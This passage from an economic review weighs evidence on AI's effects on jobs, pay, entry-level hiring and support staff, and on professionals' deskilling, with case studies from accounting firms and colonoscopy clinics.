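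### What could the Danish comparison miss?

The records end in December 2024, when most people used chatbots to answer questions and write drafts. AI agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision came later. The share of working time that American workers spent using AI also grew by about half between late 2024 and mid-2026. The Danish results are therefore weak evidence of the effect of current tools.

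The comparison also misses any effect that users and non-users share, such as a fall in fees across a whole profession. Employers might stop hiring even before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero.

They checked for such shared effects in several ways. The 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Their economic model also implies that firms adopting chatbots can affect other firms only by changing their own pay or hiring, and the adopting firms had changed neither. These checks make it unlikely that there was a large shared effect by the end of 2024. But a fall in one occupation could have offset a rise in another, leaving the 20% share unchanged, and the model does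 not cover employers who stop hiring in anticipation of AI's effects.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

Meng and Chen tested whether US employment data could rule out that employers had turned every hour saved with AI into a job cut.

Meng and Chen re-estimated two earlier comparisons of employment, and neither can rule out that all the time workers saved with AI became job cuts. Workers report saving about 0.36 hours for each hour they spend using AI. If all of that became job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. The first comparison, originally made by the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, looked at occupations more and less exposed to AI, and its data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.39%. In the second, originally by the economist Bharat Chandar, the largest compatible fall was 0.45%, against the 0.35% expected if all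 the saved time became job cuts.

The same reasoning applies to Denmark, where chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, according to Meng and Chen. Employer encouragement raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by 35 percentage points, from 41% to 76%, so it saved these workplaces roughly an extra 1% of all working time.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Effects compatible with the data | Approximate effect if all saved time became pay or job cuts |
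|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of Danish chatbot users | About 0 | Up to 2% either way | +3% |
| Hours at Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | About 0 | Up to 2% either way | −1% |
| Employment in exposed US occupations, early 2022 to early 2026 (Budget Lab's comparison) | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.6% |
| Employment in exposed US occupations, late 2022 to early 2025 (Chandar's comparison) | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | −3.9% |

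The Danish study can therefore rule out that users' pay rose by the full value of the time they saved, but not that it rose by half that value. Its result for total hours cannot rule out that all the saved time led to job cuts. Its result for young workers is more informative, because if only workers aged 22 to 25 had lost jobs, those cuts could account for at most about 36% of the saved time.

In the US comparisons, the expected falls are larger than AI's average time saving of about 2% because Meng and Chen assume that the time people spend with AI rises in proportion to their occupation's exposure, so people in exposed occupations use it much more than others. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, that time rose only about a quarter as fast. If the same holds for individual occupations, turning all the saved time into job cuts would have lowered employment in the exposed ones by only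 about 1% compared with the others. The studies would have been even less likely to detect a fall that small.

Meng and Chen chose some of the calculation's settings after seeing the results, and the gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small enough that slightly better data could close it. They also assume that job cuts per hour of AI use are the same in every occupation. The calculation does not show that any job cuts happened. In both US comparisons, the best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations grew slightly faster than elsewhere.

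The US results do rule out some claims, such as that AI has already eliminated a tenth of the jobs in the more exposed occupations without affecting the others. Both comparisons would have shown a loss that large.

### What do the latest US figures show?

The Budget Lab has repeatedly checked whether workers are moving out of occupations exposed to AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if tools such as ChatGPT were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should work in the occupations most at risk. The mix of occupations remained broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab's 14 October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment.

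The analysis covers workers of all ages, but the US data include too few people in a single profession to show much about it. Many such studies use the government's household survey, which covers around 60,000 households a month. If each household has one worker, an occupation with 0.2% of all workers has only about 120 people in the survey, and a few of them changing jobs can look like a trend.

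Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) looked at unemployment instead. Its measure of exposure combines what an LLM could do with what people use Claude for at work, and gives more weight to automating a task than to assisting a person. Workers in the most exposed occupations are more likely to be older, female, highly educated and well paid. Anthropic found no clear rise in their unemployment compared with other workers. Anthropic sells this technology, but Meng and Chen got a similar result from public data. Between November 2022 and January 2026, the unemployment rate of exposed workers rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to others, which could be chance.

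However, unemployment is a poor measure of displacement. Anthropic estimated that it could detect a rise of about one percentage point, a large change for well-paid office workers, so it could miss smaller rises. Many job losses also disappear from the figures quickly, because about 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking within a month. A bookkeeper who loses her job doesn't count as unemployed once she takes a worse job in a shop or retires early.

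In a more recent news report, *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) write that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Wilkins (2026), in another report, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, also sees an impact, but a smaller one than many people expected. Slower hiring alone does not show that AI is responsible, though.

Announced layoffs are an even less reliable guide. US employers attributed 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, only 4.5% of all the cuts they announced (Fortune, 2026). The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some of these firms had hired too many people and preferred to present the layoffs as progress. The figure also leaves out jobs that firms cut by not replacing people who leave.

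The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence on AI's current effects as inconclusive. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is likely to be small, although AI may be making it harder for new graduates to find work.

### Has pay slowed in the most exposed occupations?

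Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argue in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that AI has reduced pay rather than jobs. They estimate that after ChatGPT's release, inflation-adjusted wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, and they found no significant effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI.

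The difference-in-differences comparison covers 321 US occupations from 2015 to 2025. An occupation counts as highly exposed if, in Anthropic's data, people use Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Only 11 qualify, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, medical records specialists and financial analysts.

The comparison group includes lawyers, accountants, tax preparers, paralegals, bookkeepers and doctors, so the result does not directly measure AI's effect on their pay. If AI had also slowed accountants' pay growth, pay in the comparison group would have grown more slowly and the estimated effect would have been smaller. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on pay among the best-paid quarter of occupations.

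The estimate also depends heavily on the definition of high exposure. When Edlich and Slok lowered the threshold from 50% of tasks to 40%, the effect shrank from 6.7% to 1.9%. When they raised it to 60%, the effect was 1.7% and could have been due to chance. They describe the main result of 6.7% as lying between these two estimates, but it is more than three times as large as either. If AI were the cause, one would expect the strictest definition to show the largest effect.

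One possible explanation is that Edlich and Slok used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1, rather than comparing the 11 highly exposed occupations with the others. They report separate estimates for blue-collar occupations, but none of the 11 is blue-collar, so they could not have compared exposed and unexposed occupations within that group. If they did use the score, 6.7% is the predicted difference between an occupation where AI does none of the tasks and one where it does all of them. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the others about 0.16, so the predicted difference between the two groups would be only about 3%.

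A trend that began before ChatGPT could produce the same result. The method compares average pay in 2023 to 2025 with average pay in 2015 to 2022, periods whose midpoints are five and a half years apart. If pay in exposed occupations had grown one percentage point a year more slowly than in other occupations since 2015, the method would show a loss of about 5.5% even if nothing had changed when ChatGPT arrived. Edlich and Slok adjust for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect all occupations in a given year, but not for trends that already differed between occupations.

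The wage data also make it hard to separate pay before and after ChatGPT's release, because each year's figures combine six rounds of a government survey, held six months apart. Edlich and Slok count the May 2023 figures as after the release, but most of the data in them were collected before it.

Pay in the comparison group may have risen for separate reasons. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that electricians and construction workers are in high demand to build data centres. Their raises widen the pay gap with programmers even if AI has not affected programmers' pay. The wider gap would then be an effect of the AI boom, but not of employers using AI to hold down office workers' wages.

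Other evidence does not support a general fall in pay. The Danish study found no loss of earnings among people known to use chatbots. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found the opposite pattern to Edlich and Slok. Employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, especially young workers, rather than how much they paid.

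An average can also hide pay rises for some workers and losses for others. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis, Davis distinguishes textbook knowledge from knowledge gained through experience. AI may replace textbook knowledge and make experience more valuable, and early wage and employment data suggest that both may be happening. A tax adviser who knows which risks a client will accept could then earn more, while one who mainly knows the rules could earn less.

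## Are beginners and support staff losing work?

Since late 2022, employment has weakened among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Law, accounting and consulting firms have also cut or moved thousands of support jobs. AI probably contributed to both trends, but no study has cleanly separated its effect from those of higher interest rates, weak demand and cheaper labour abroad.

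### The 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. In the August 2026 revision of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work LLMs could take over.

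Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall.

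A gap like this can widen when people move into less exposed occupations, as Meng and Chen note, so the 19% is not the share of young workers in exposed occupations who lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each have 100 young workers, and five move from the first to the second. The numbers become 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, although everyone still has a job. In the ADP data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group, by up to 11%, so young people did not find enough work elsewhere to keep up with older workers.

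The gap opened because of changes in hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young workers because of AI, departures from exposed occupations should have risen.

The gap also depends on how people use AI. The researchers used Anthropic's data on Claude to group occupations by whether people mostly have the chatbot complete tasks or mostly use it for assistance. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used AI more for assistance.

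The 19% figure is a better guide to bookkeeping than to law. By the researchers' measure, bookkeeping clerks, receptionists and office clerks have relatively high exposure, while lawyers have low exposure compared with other people who can work from home. The figure covers almost no very small practices, since few of the firms have fewer than 10 employees.

A large Census Bureau survey shows a much smaller gap for the whole economy than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the survey grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. The ADP gap over the same period was 13 points. In professional, information and financial services, which include law and accounting firms, the two sources show similar gaps, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health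 and public administration, where the Census survey shows young workers doing better in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain some of the difference between the sources.

A second US study, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), used government records that link workers to their employers. It compared narrowly defined industries within each state, such as accounting firms in Ohio. In the 20% of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4% in the 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it remained stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

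By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because these employers had fewer young workers. For example, an employer with 100 young workers that hires 40 people a year has a hiring rate of 40%. If its young staff falls to 88 and it hires 35 people a year, the rate is still about 40%, even though it hires five fewer people.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners?

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, because comparing occupations or industries cannot show whether the employers that stopped hiring were the ones using AI. It uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of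 the jobs.

Until the end of 2022, the number of junior employees followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Six quarters later, adopters had about 9% fewer junior employees than expected from the comparison with other firms. Senior employment did not diverge in this way. Adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors they already had became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

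Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. For example, a technology firm that hired too many graduates in 2021 might adopt AI early and stop recruiting. Hosseini and Lichtinger got a similar result when they compared juniors and seniors within the same firm and allowed for changes in each industry. They also found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms was more sensitive to interest rates.

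Humlum and Vestergaard, however, found no such gap for young workers at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The results may differ because the studies define adoption differently. A firm that hires specialists to build AI into its work may have decided to do without some trainees, while one that lets its accountants draft letters with ChatGPT may have changed little else. The American measure also misses firms whose employees use AI without a specialist, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

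In both American studies, hiring slowed almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but few firms could have automated much work by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it directly. If it is right, some of the decline could reverse where AI turns out to be less capable than employers expected.

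None of this contradicts the trials in which AI helped weaker law students more than stronger ones. Lichtinger notes in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments give everyone the same task. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients. AI can make the associate much better at drafting and still lead the partner to hire one associate instead of two, an effect on hiring that these trials cannot measure.

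### Interest rates, earlier trends and education

In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue that young office workers are suffering from the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the two economists date the turning point in employment to months before ChatGPT's release. Google sells AI and would benefit if people blamed something else, but the timing is a fair objection to blaming AI.

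Interest rates probably explain part of the early decline. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the fall in young workers' relative employment to them. They explain the later period poorly, because the ADP gap kept widening for almost three years after rates peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changed the ADP estimate. But that sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the rate rises affected office work.

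Part of the decline reversed a pandemic boom. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office work was safer than shop or restaurant work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, cancelled the boom. A return to normal cannot explain the other 17, which came later.

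A weak labour market might explain the relative decline for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Meng and Chen report similar declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before chatbots. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young Americans both with and without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations, so something besides AI must be holding back hiring.

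Adjusting for education changes the ADP estimate the most. Without any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference shrank to 9 points. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, the same comparison reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

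This result has two possible interpretations. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or graduates may have learned less during the pandemic. In either case, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. Alternatively, AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect from the estimate. But weaker graduates cannot be the whole explanation, because employment of young workers also fell in the most exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

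### Which data would settle the question?

If AI is the reason firms are hiring fewer beginners, beginner hiring should fall at firms after they adopt it, mostly in jobs whose tasks AI can do. If the cause is a weak economy, beginner hiring should also fall at similar firms without AI, and recover when the economy does.

Testing this requires frequent records of every worker's age, occupation and employer, plus the date each employer started using AI and what it uses AI for. No current US source has all of this. ADP hides the names of its client firms from the researchers, who therefore cannot match the firms to information on AI use, and Tucker's records show industries but not occupations. The Danish records come closest, but Humlum and Vestergaard's analysis stops in December 2024, so extending it to 2026 would be especially useful.

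Even those data would miss some of the hiring cuts that firms make in anticipation of AI. A large accounting firm could provide stronger evidence by giving a new AI tool to randomly chosen offices first, then comparing how many trainees those offices and the others recruit over the following year.

### Job advertisements and graduate intakes

Job advertisements are more up to date than official employment figures, and they often show large falls. Adzuna, a job search site, had about 80 advertisements for financial analysts in London in June 2026, down from more than 350 four years earlier, according to Sizov's Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article (2026). White-collar jobs made up a quarter of all its London advertisements, down from nearly half in 2022. The Business Times' *AI turns coders, lawyers and analysts into ghosts of London's past* (2026) reports that advertisements for corporate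 lawyers and management consultants in the City of London fell from hundreds to double digits.

These figures come from one website, and employers may have moved their advertisements elsewhere. The comparison also starts in 2022, when firms were recruiting heavily after the pandemic. Official data for finance look far less alarming. *Financial services hiring in London has never been so average* (Toulon, 2026) reports that the UK's financial sector had about 30,000 vacancies in summer 2026, only 9% below its average since 2001. That figure covers the whole country and every kind of finance job, so a collapse in one occupation in London could go unnoticed.

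Vacancies can also fall sharply without any loss of jobs. Suppose a law firm employs 100 paralegals and replaces everyone who leaves. If 20 leave in a normal year but only eight leave when jobs are scarce, the firm advertises 60% fewer vacancies but still has 100 paralegals. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) reports that paralegal vacancies have fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of qualified solicitors has continued to grow. Fewer vacancies make it harder to become a paralegal, but the fall does not show how many paralegal jobs have been lost.

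Employers can also change a job while keeping its title. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From late 2023, the advertised jobs contained less of the work that AI can speed up. About 52% of this change came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39% from rewriting the duties of similar ones. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers, and that employers increasingly asked for experience for jobs with the same titles.

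The number of graduates a firm recruits is better evidence than its job advertisements. City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work* reports that the UK's four largest accounting firms have all cut their graduate intakes: KPMG by a third, from 1,399 to 942, Deloitte by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%. The article attributes the cuts to AI, but also to a slump in consulting and the firms' wish to protect partners' pay. *PwC's U.K. chief admits he's cutting back entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2025) describes PwC's approach to AI as "watch and wait", which fits the idea that firms hold back until they know what AI can do.

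British employers also have reasons unrelated to AI for hiring fewer graduates. *Graduate jobs market slumps to new low* (Armstrong, 2026) lists rising employment costs as well as AI. In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026), LinkedIn's UK head says AI is not the main reason hiring has fallen faster in London than in any other major British city, though LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, sells AI.

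### Bookkeepers, secretaries, paralegals and scribes

AI's effect on each kind of support staff is harder to determine. Most employment studies combine many occupations, and official US figures for a single occupation are slow to show a sudden fall in jobs.

Software was taking over parts of these jobs long before ChatGPT. Speech recognition typed doctors' dictation, accounting programs imported bank transactions, and many lawyers wrote their own emails instead of dictating letters to a secretary. A fall in employment after 2022 is therefore evidence of AI's effect only if it is faster than the earlier fall.

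The ADP data provide indirect evidence about bookkeepers. Bookkeeping and auditing clerks, like receptionists and office clerks, are exposed to AI and usually cannot work from home. Among occupations that usually cannot be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. A shift to remote work, or to remote workers abroad, is therefore unlikely to be the only explanation for the slower growth.

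A Dallas Fed analysis of the government's household survey found some decline in employment for young workers in the group most exposed to AI, but little sign of widespread disruption. Secretaries and administrative assistants are among the three most common occupations in that group. It also includes customer service staff and shop supervisors, so the decline among secretaries may have been larger or smaller than in the group as a whole.

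Medical transcriptionists and human scribes face the most direct competition, because an AI scribe produces the same note they would. Hospitals pay for AI scribes partly with what they save on human ones, which is a clear sign of displacement but not a measure of how many people have lost work. Human scribes may keep some jobs where they save doctors more time than AI does.

### Which firms have cut support staff?

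Large professional firms cut many support jobs in 2025 and early 2026. *PwC, EY lay off executive assistants as AI accelerates*, a Bloomberg News report in Accounting Today, covers cuts at accounting and consulting firms. Bloomberg Law's *PwC Eliminates 150 Support Jobs as Part of 'Modernization' Bid* (2025) and *Wake Up Call* (2025) describe earlier cuts at PwC and the law firm Clifford Chance. The legal news site RollOnFriday reported cuts at Baker McKenzie, another law firm.

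| Firm | Date | Support jobs cut or moved | Reasons the firm gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, US | 2025 | More than 100 executive assistants, with the work moved to the Caribbean | None reported |
| PwC, US | November 2025 | About 150, including marketing and human resources | Simpler back office, new AI tools |
| Clifford Chance, London | November 2025 | About 50, with another 35 jobs changed | AI, changing demand, cheaper offices elsewhere |
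| PwC, US | February 2026 | About 600, including executive assistants and recruiters | Becoming more digital and efficient |
| Baker McKenzie, worldwide | February 2026 | About 600 to 1,000 | New ways of working, including AI, and efficiency |

Some of these numbers are estimates from people inside the firms. Legal Cheek's *Baker McKenzie to cut business services roles as AI use grows* (2026) puts the firm's planned cuts at roughly 600 roles, while the legal news site Above the Law puts them at a little more than 700. All three outlets agree that the firm planned to cut less than a tenth of its support staff. PwC's two rounds of cuts totaled about 7.5% of the 10,000 support staff it had in the US.

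McKinsey's leaders had discussed cutting about 10% of staff in departments that do not deal with clients, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Bosses Plot Thousands of Job Cuts With Fees Under Fire* (2025). A few weeks earlier, the firm had cut about 200 technology jobs, as Bloomberg's *McKinsey Cuts About 200 Tech Jobs, Shifts More Roles to AI* (2025) reports. KPMG Australia planned to move about 200 executive assistants' jobs to the Philippines.

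### Why might a firm blame AI?

Moving a job abroad suggests that AI cannot yet do it. EY would not need an assistant in the Caribbean to manage a partner's diary if software could do it alone. Clifford Chance also has cheaper offices in Poland, India and Newcastle (Legal IT Insider, *Clifford Chance to cut around 10% of business services roles in London*, 2025). But firms are cutting jobs in cheaper locations too. PwC's cuts in February included about 170 recruiting staff in Buenos Aires, and Baker McKenzie's included jobs in Manila and Belfast.

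Weak demand is another reason for job cuts. The US consulting industry grew by almost 13% in 2022 but only about 4% in 2025. Semafor's *McKinsey eyes thousands of jobs cuts* (2025) reports that clients have become more careful with money. Firms under pressure on fees tend to cut support staff first, because those staff do not bill clients.

A profitable firm may also cut support staff to raise its partners' income. Clifford Chance's revenue rose by 9% in the year before its cuts, and its equity partners received more than £2.1 million each, according to City AM's *Clifford Chance AI-driven redundancies hit London business service roles*. The firm was not short of money, though this does not prove that it made the cuts to raise partners' pay.

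Saying that AI can do the work sounds better than admitting any of these reasons, because it makes the firm look modern and suggests that clients will get the same service. Consultancies have an extra incentive, because they sell advice on using AI and can present their own offices as an example. Fiona Czerniawska, who runs a company that researches the consulting industry, suspects some firms of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

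The research company Gartner found that productivity gains from AI caused less than 1% of job losses in 2025, Legal IT Insider reports. Employers blamed AI for 4.5% of the cuts they announced. The two figures may not cover the same job losses, but the difference suggests that employers often exaggerate AI's role. The recruiters in ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?* also think inefficiency and high staffing costs matter more than AI at law firms. One calls AI an "accelerant" that has exposed existing inefficiencies.

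Firms can still cut jobs because of AI before it is able to do the work. People familiar with PwC's February cuts told Bloomberg that the firm was preparing for automation as well as saving money. Other staff then have to do the work that remains. Jonathan Peddie, a former partner at Baker McKenzie, complained that cuts to support staff had left partners doing marketing tasks and formatting slides. If a partner who bills hundreds of dollars an hour does this work, the firm may save less than it expected.

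### Who holds these jobs, and where do people go next?

Some support jobs pay well without requiring a degree from a leading university. Executive assistants earn about $79,000 on average in New York and £43,000 in London, and up to $140,000 at top finance firms. A former assistant may struggle to match that salary in a job where employers mainly look at qualifications.

In the ADP data and two government surveys, women at every age are more likely than men to work in occupations that AI could affect. Employment has fallen more steeply among young women than among young men because more young women work in the occupations that are shrinking. In the occupations most exposed to AI, men are more likely than women to do technical work such as software development.

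Experience may protect support staff less than it protects professionals. In the ADP data for occupations where few workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. An OECD working paper, *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, says that women, older workers and people without degrees may have less access to new jobs that involve AI and to the tools that would make them more productive.

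Some assistants may return to similar work with different duties. The British arm of the accounting firm Grant Thornton laid off some executive assistants in 2025 and has since advertised for new ones who can use AI to improve how the firm works. Others may move abroad with their job, retire, or take worse-paid work, but there is little evidence on how many do each.

The ADP study counts jobs at the firms in its sample, so it cannot track a secretary who leaves for an employer outside it. LinkedIn profiles show people's moves from job to job, but clerical workers may be less likely to keep one up to date. Unemployment insurance claims are more promising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that used them and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in occupations exposed to AI. Linking the claims to later pay records would show how long displaced clerical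 workers stay out of work and how much less they earn afterwards.

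## Do professionals lose skills when AI does the work?

Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would exercise it. In one experiment, programmers who had AI help learned less about an unfamiliar tool. One study suggests that experienced doctors got worse at spotting growths in the bowel after using AI. No study yet seems to have measured whether chatbots have made practising doctors, lawyers or accountants worse at working without them.

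Professionals can also keep their skills and still accept a wrong answer because the tool gave it, which is known as over-reliance. Each of these problems needs a different test:

| Problem | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | An experienced tax adviser can no longer work out a relief unaided | Testing people without the tool before and after months of use, and comparing them with people who never had it |
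| Never acquiring a skill | A trainee whose chatbot writes every memo never learns to build an argument | Giving the tool to randomly chosen beginners, then testing all of them later without it |
| Over-reliance | A doctor prescribes a wrong dose that the tool suggested | Planting errors in the tool's answers and counting how many users accept them |

Most trials of AI at work measure how well people perform while using the tool, so they can't show whether people's skills without it change. If a law student writes a better memo with AI, for example, the memo doesn't show whether the student learned anything.

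### What doctors and lawyers say about their skills

Doctors worry much more about trainees losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 1,163 doctors answered a question about this. About 70% were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), 40% about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. Among doctors with less than 10 years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than 30 years. Younger doctors still have more to learn and will work with AI for longer.

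These answers are predictions, so they don't show that anyone has lost a skill. Respondents may also be too optimistic about their own skills. A doctor can reasonably believe that some colleagues will lose skills and that she won't, but some doctors who believe this will be wrong.

Lawyers seem less worried. Bloomberg Law concluded from its June 2026 survey that AI is not eroding their skills. But lawyers who use AI every day rarely work without it, so they have little chance to notice if they have become slower or less accurate on their own, especially since their finished work may be better with AI's help. They may also be reluctant to admit a decline. Doctors at UCSF were poor judges of how much time their AI scribe saved, and a gradual loss of skill is probably harder to notice than a change in working hours.

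In a British survey by LexisNexis, however, 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms said they were completely dependent on AI, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). LexisNexis' *Scaling up* reports that the survey covered 543 legal professionals in total, so the 15% represents at most about 80 people and probably far fewer. Lawyers can also depend on a tool without losing skills. Many would say they depend on email, although they could still write a letter.

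### An accounting firm that forgot how its own work was done

A whole firm can lose a skill without noticing, as a case from before chatbots shows. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. One department kept other companies' accounts, including records of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery.

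Fixed assets are difficult because the accounts and the tax return often spread an asset's cost over time in different ways. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. The client deducts €10,000 a year in its accounts, but for tax it can deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year. After two years, the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax. Somebody has to track that €23,750 difference and do the same for every other asset, and a client may have hundreds.

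Until 2008, the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought specialised software that calculated the deductions, incorporated changes in the law, and produced reports in the format of the official tax form. The software also provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at them. The firm made one employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date. One accountant recalled losing interest during the training sessions because the software took care of everything.

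The accountants gradually stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax authority asked a question, one of them copied the answer the software suggested. The software was almost always right, so nothing went wrong for seven years.

In 2015, managers replaced the old software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the employee responsible for the training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax authority began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The accountants had not known that the old software recorded these differences, or that anyone needed to.

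The firm had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the errors. Its accountants studied tax law and the software's manual, and worked backwards from old client files to find out how the software had made its calculations. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

All three problems occurred at this firm. An accountant with long experience of fixed assets had forgotten how to do the work. Two others had joined around when the software arrived and never learned the finer points. Both the experienced accountant and the newer ones had sent off reports without checking them. If asked in 2014 whether software was eroding their skills, these accountants would probably have said no. Even afterwards, one of them insisted there had been no danger, because the software worked.

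Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied mainly on 25 interviews, all held after the firm had dropped the software. They did not test anyone's skills, so they cannot say how much each accountant had forgotten. The software also followed fixed rules and was much more reliable than an LLM. An LLM's more frequent mistakes may keep some users alert, but they also do more harm when users stop checking.

### Did doctors get worse at finding growths in the bowel?

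The best-known measurement of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the live video. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

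The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.6 and 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The researchers suspect that doctors get used to seeing the marks and look less attentively without them.

However, the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on this.

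The results with the AI switched on also suggest that something else changed. In another trial, the same tool had raised detection by about 20%, so it should have raised the doctors' rate from 28.4% to about 34% if their skills had stayed the same. Instead, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations where they used it. They may have become less attentive when working with the AI too, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection with or without it. In that case, AI caused less than the full 6-point fall. A comparison with clinics that never introduced the software would have helped to separate these explanations.

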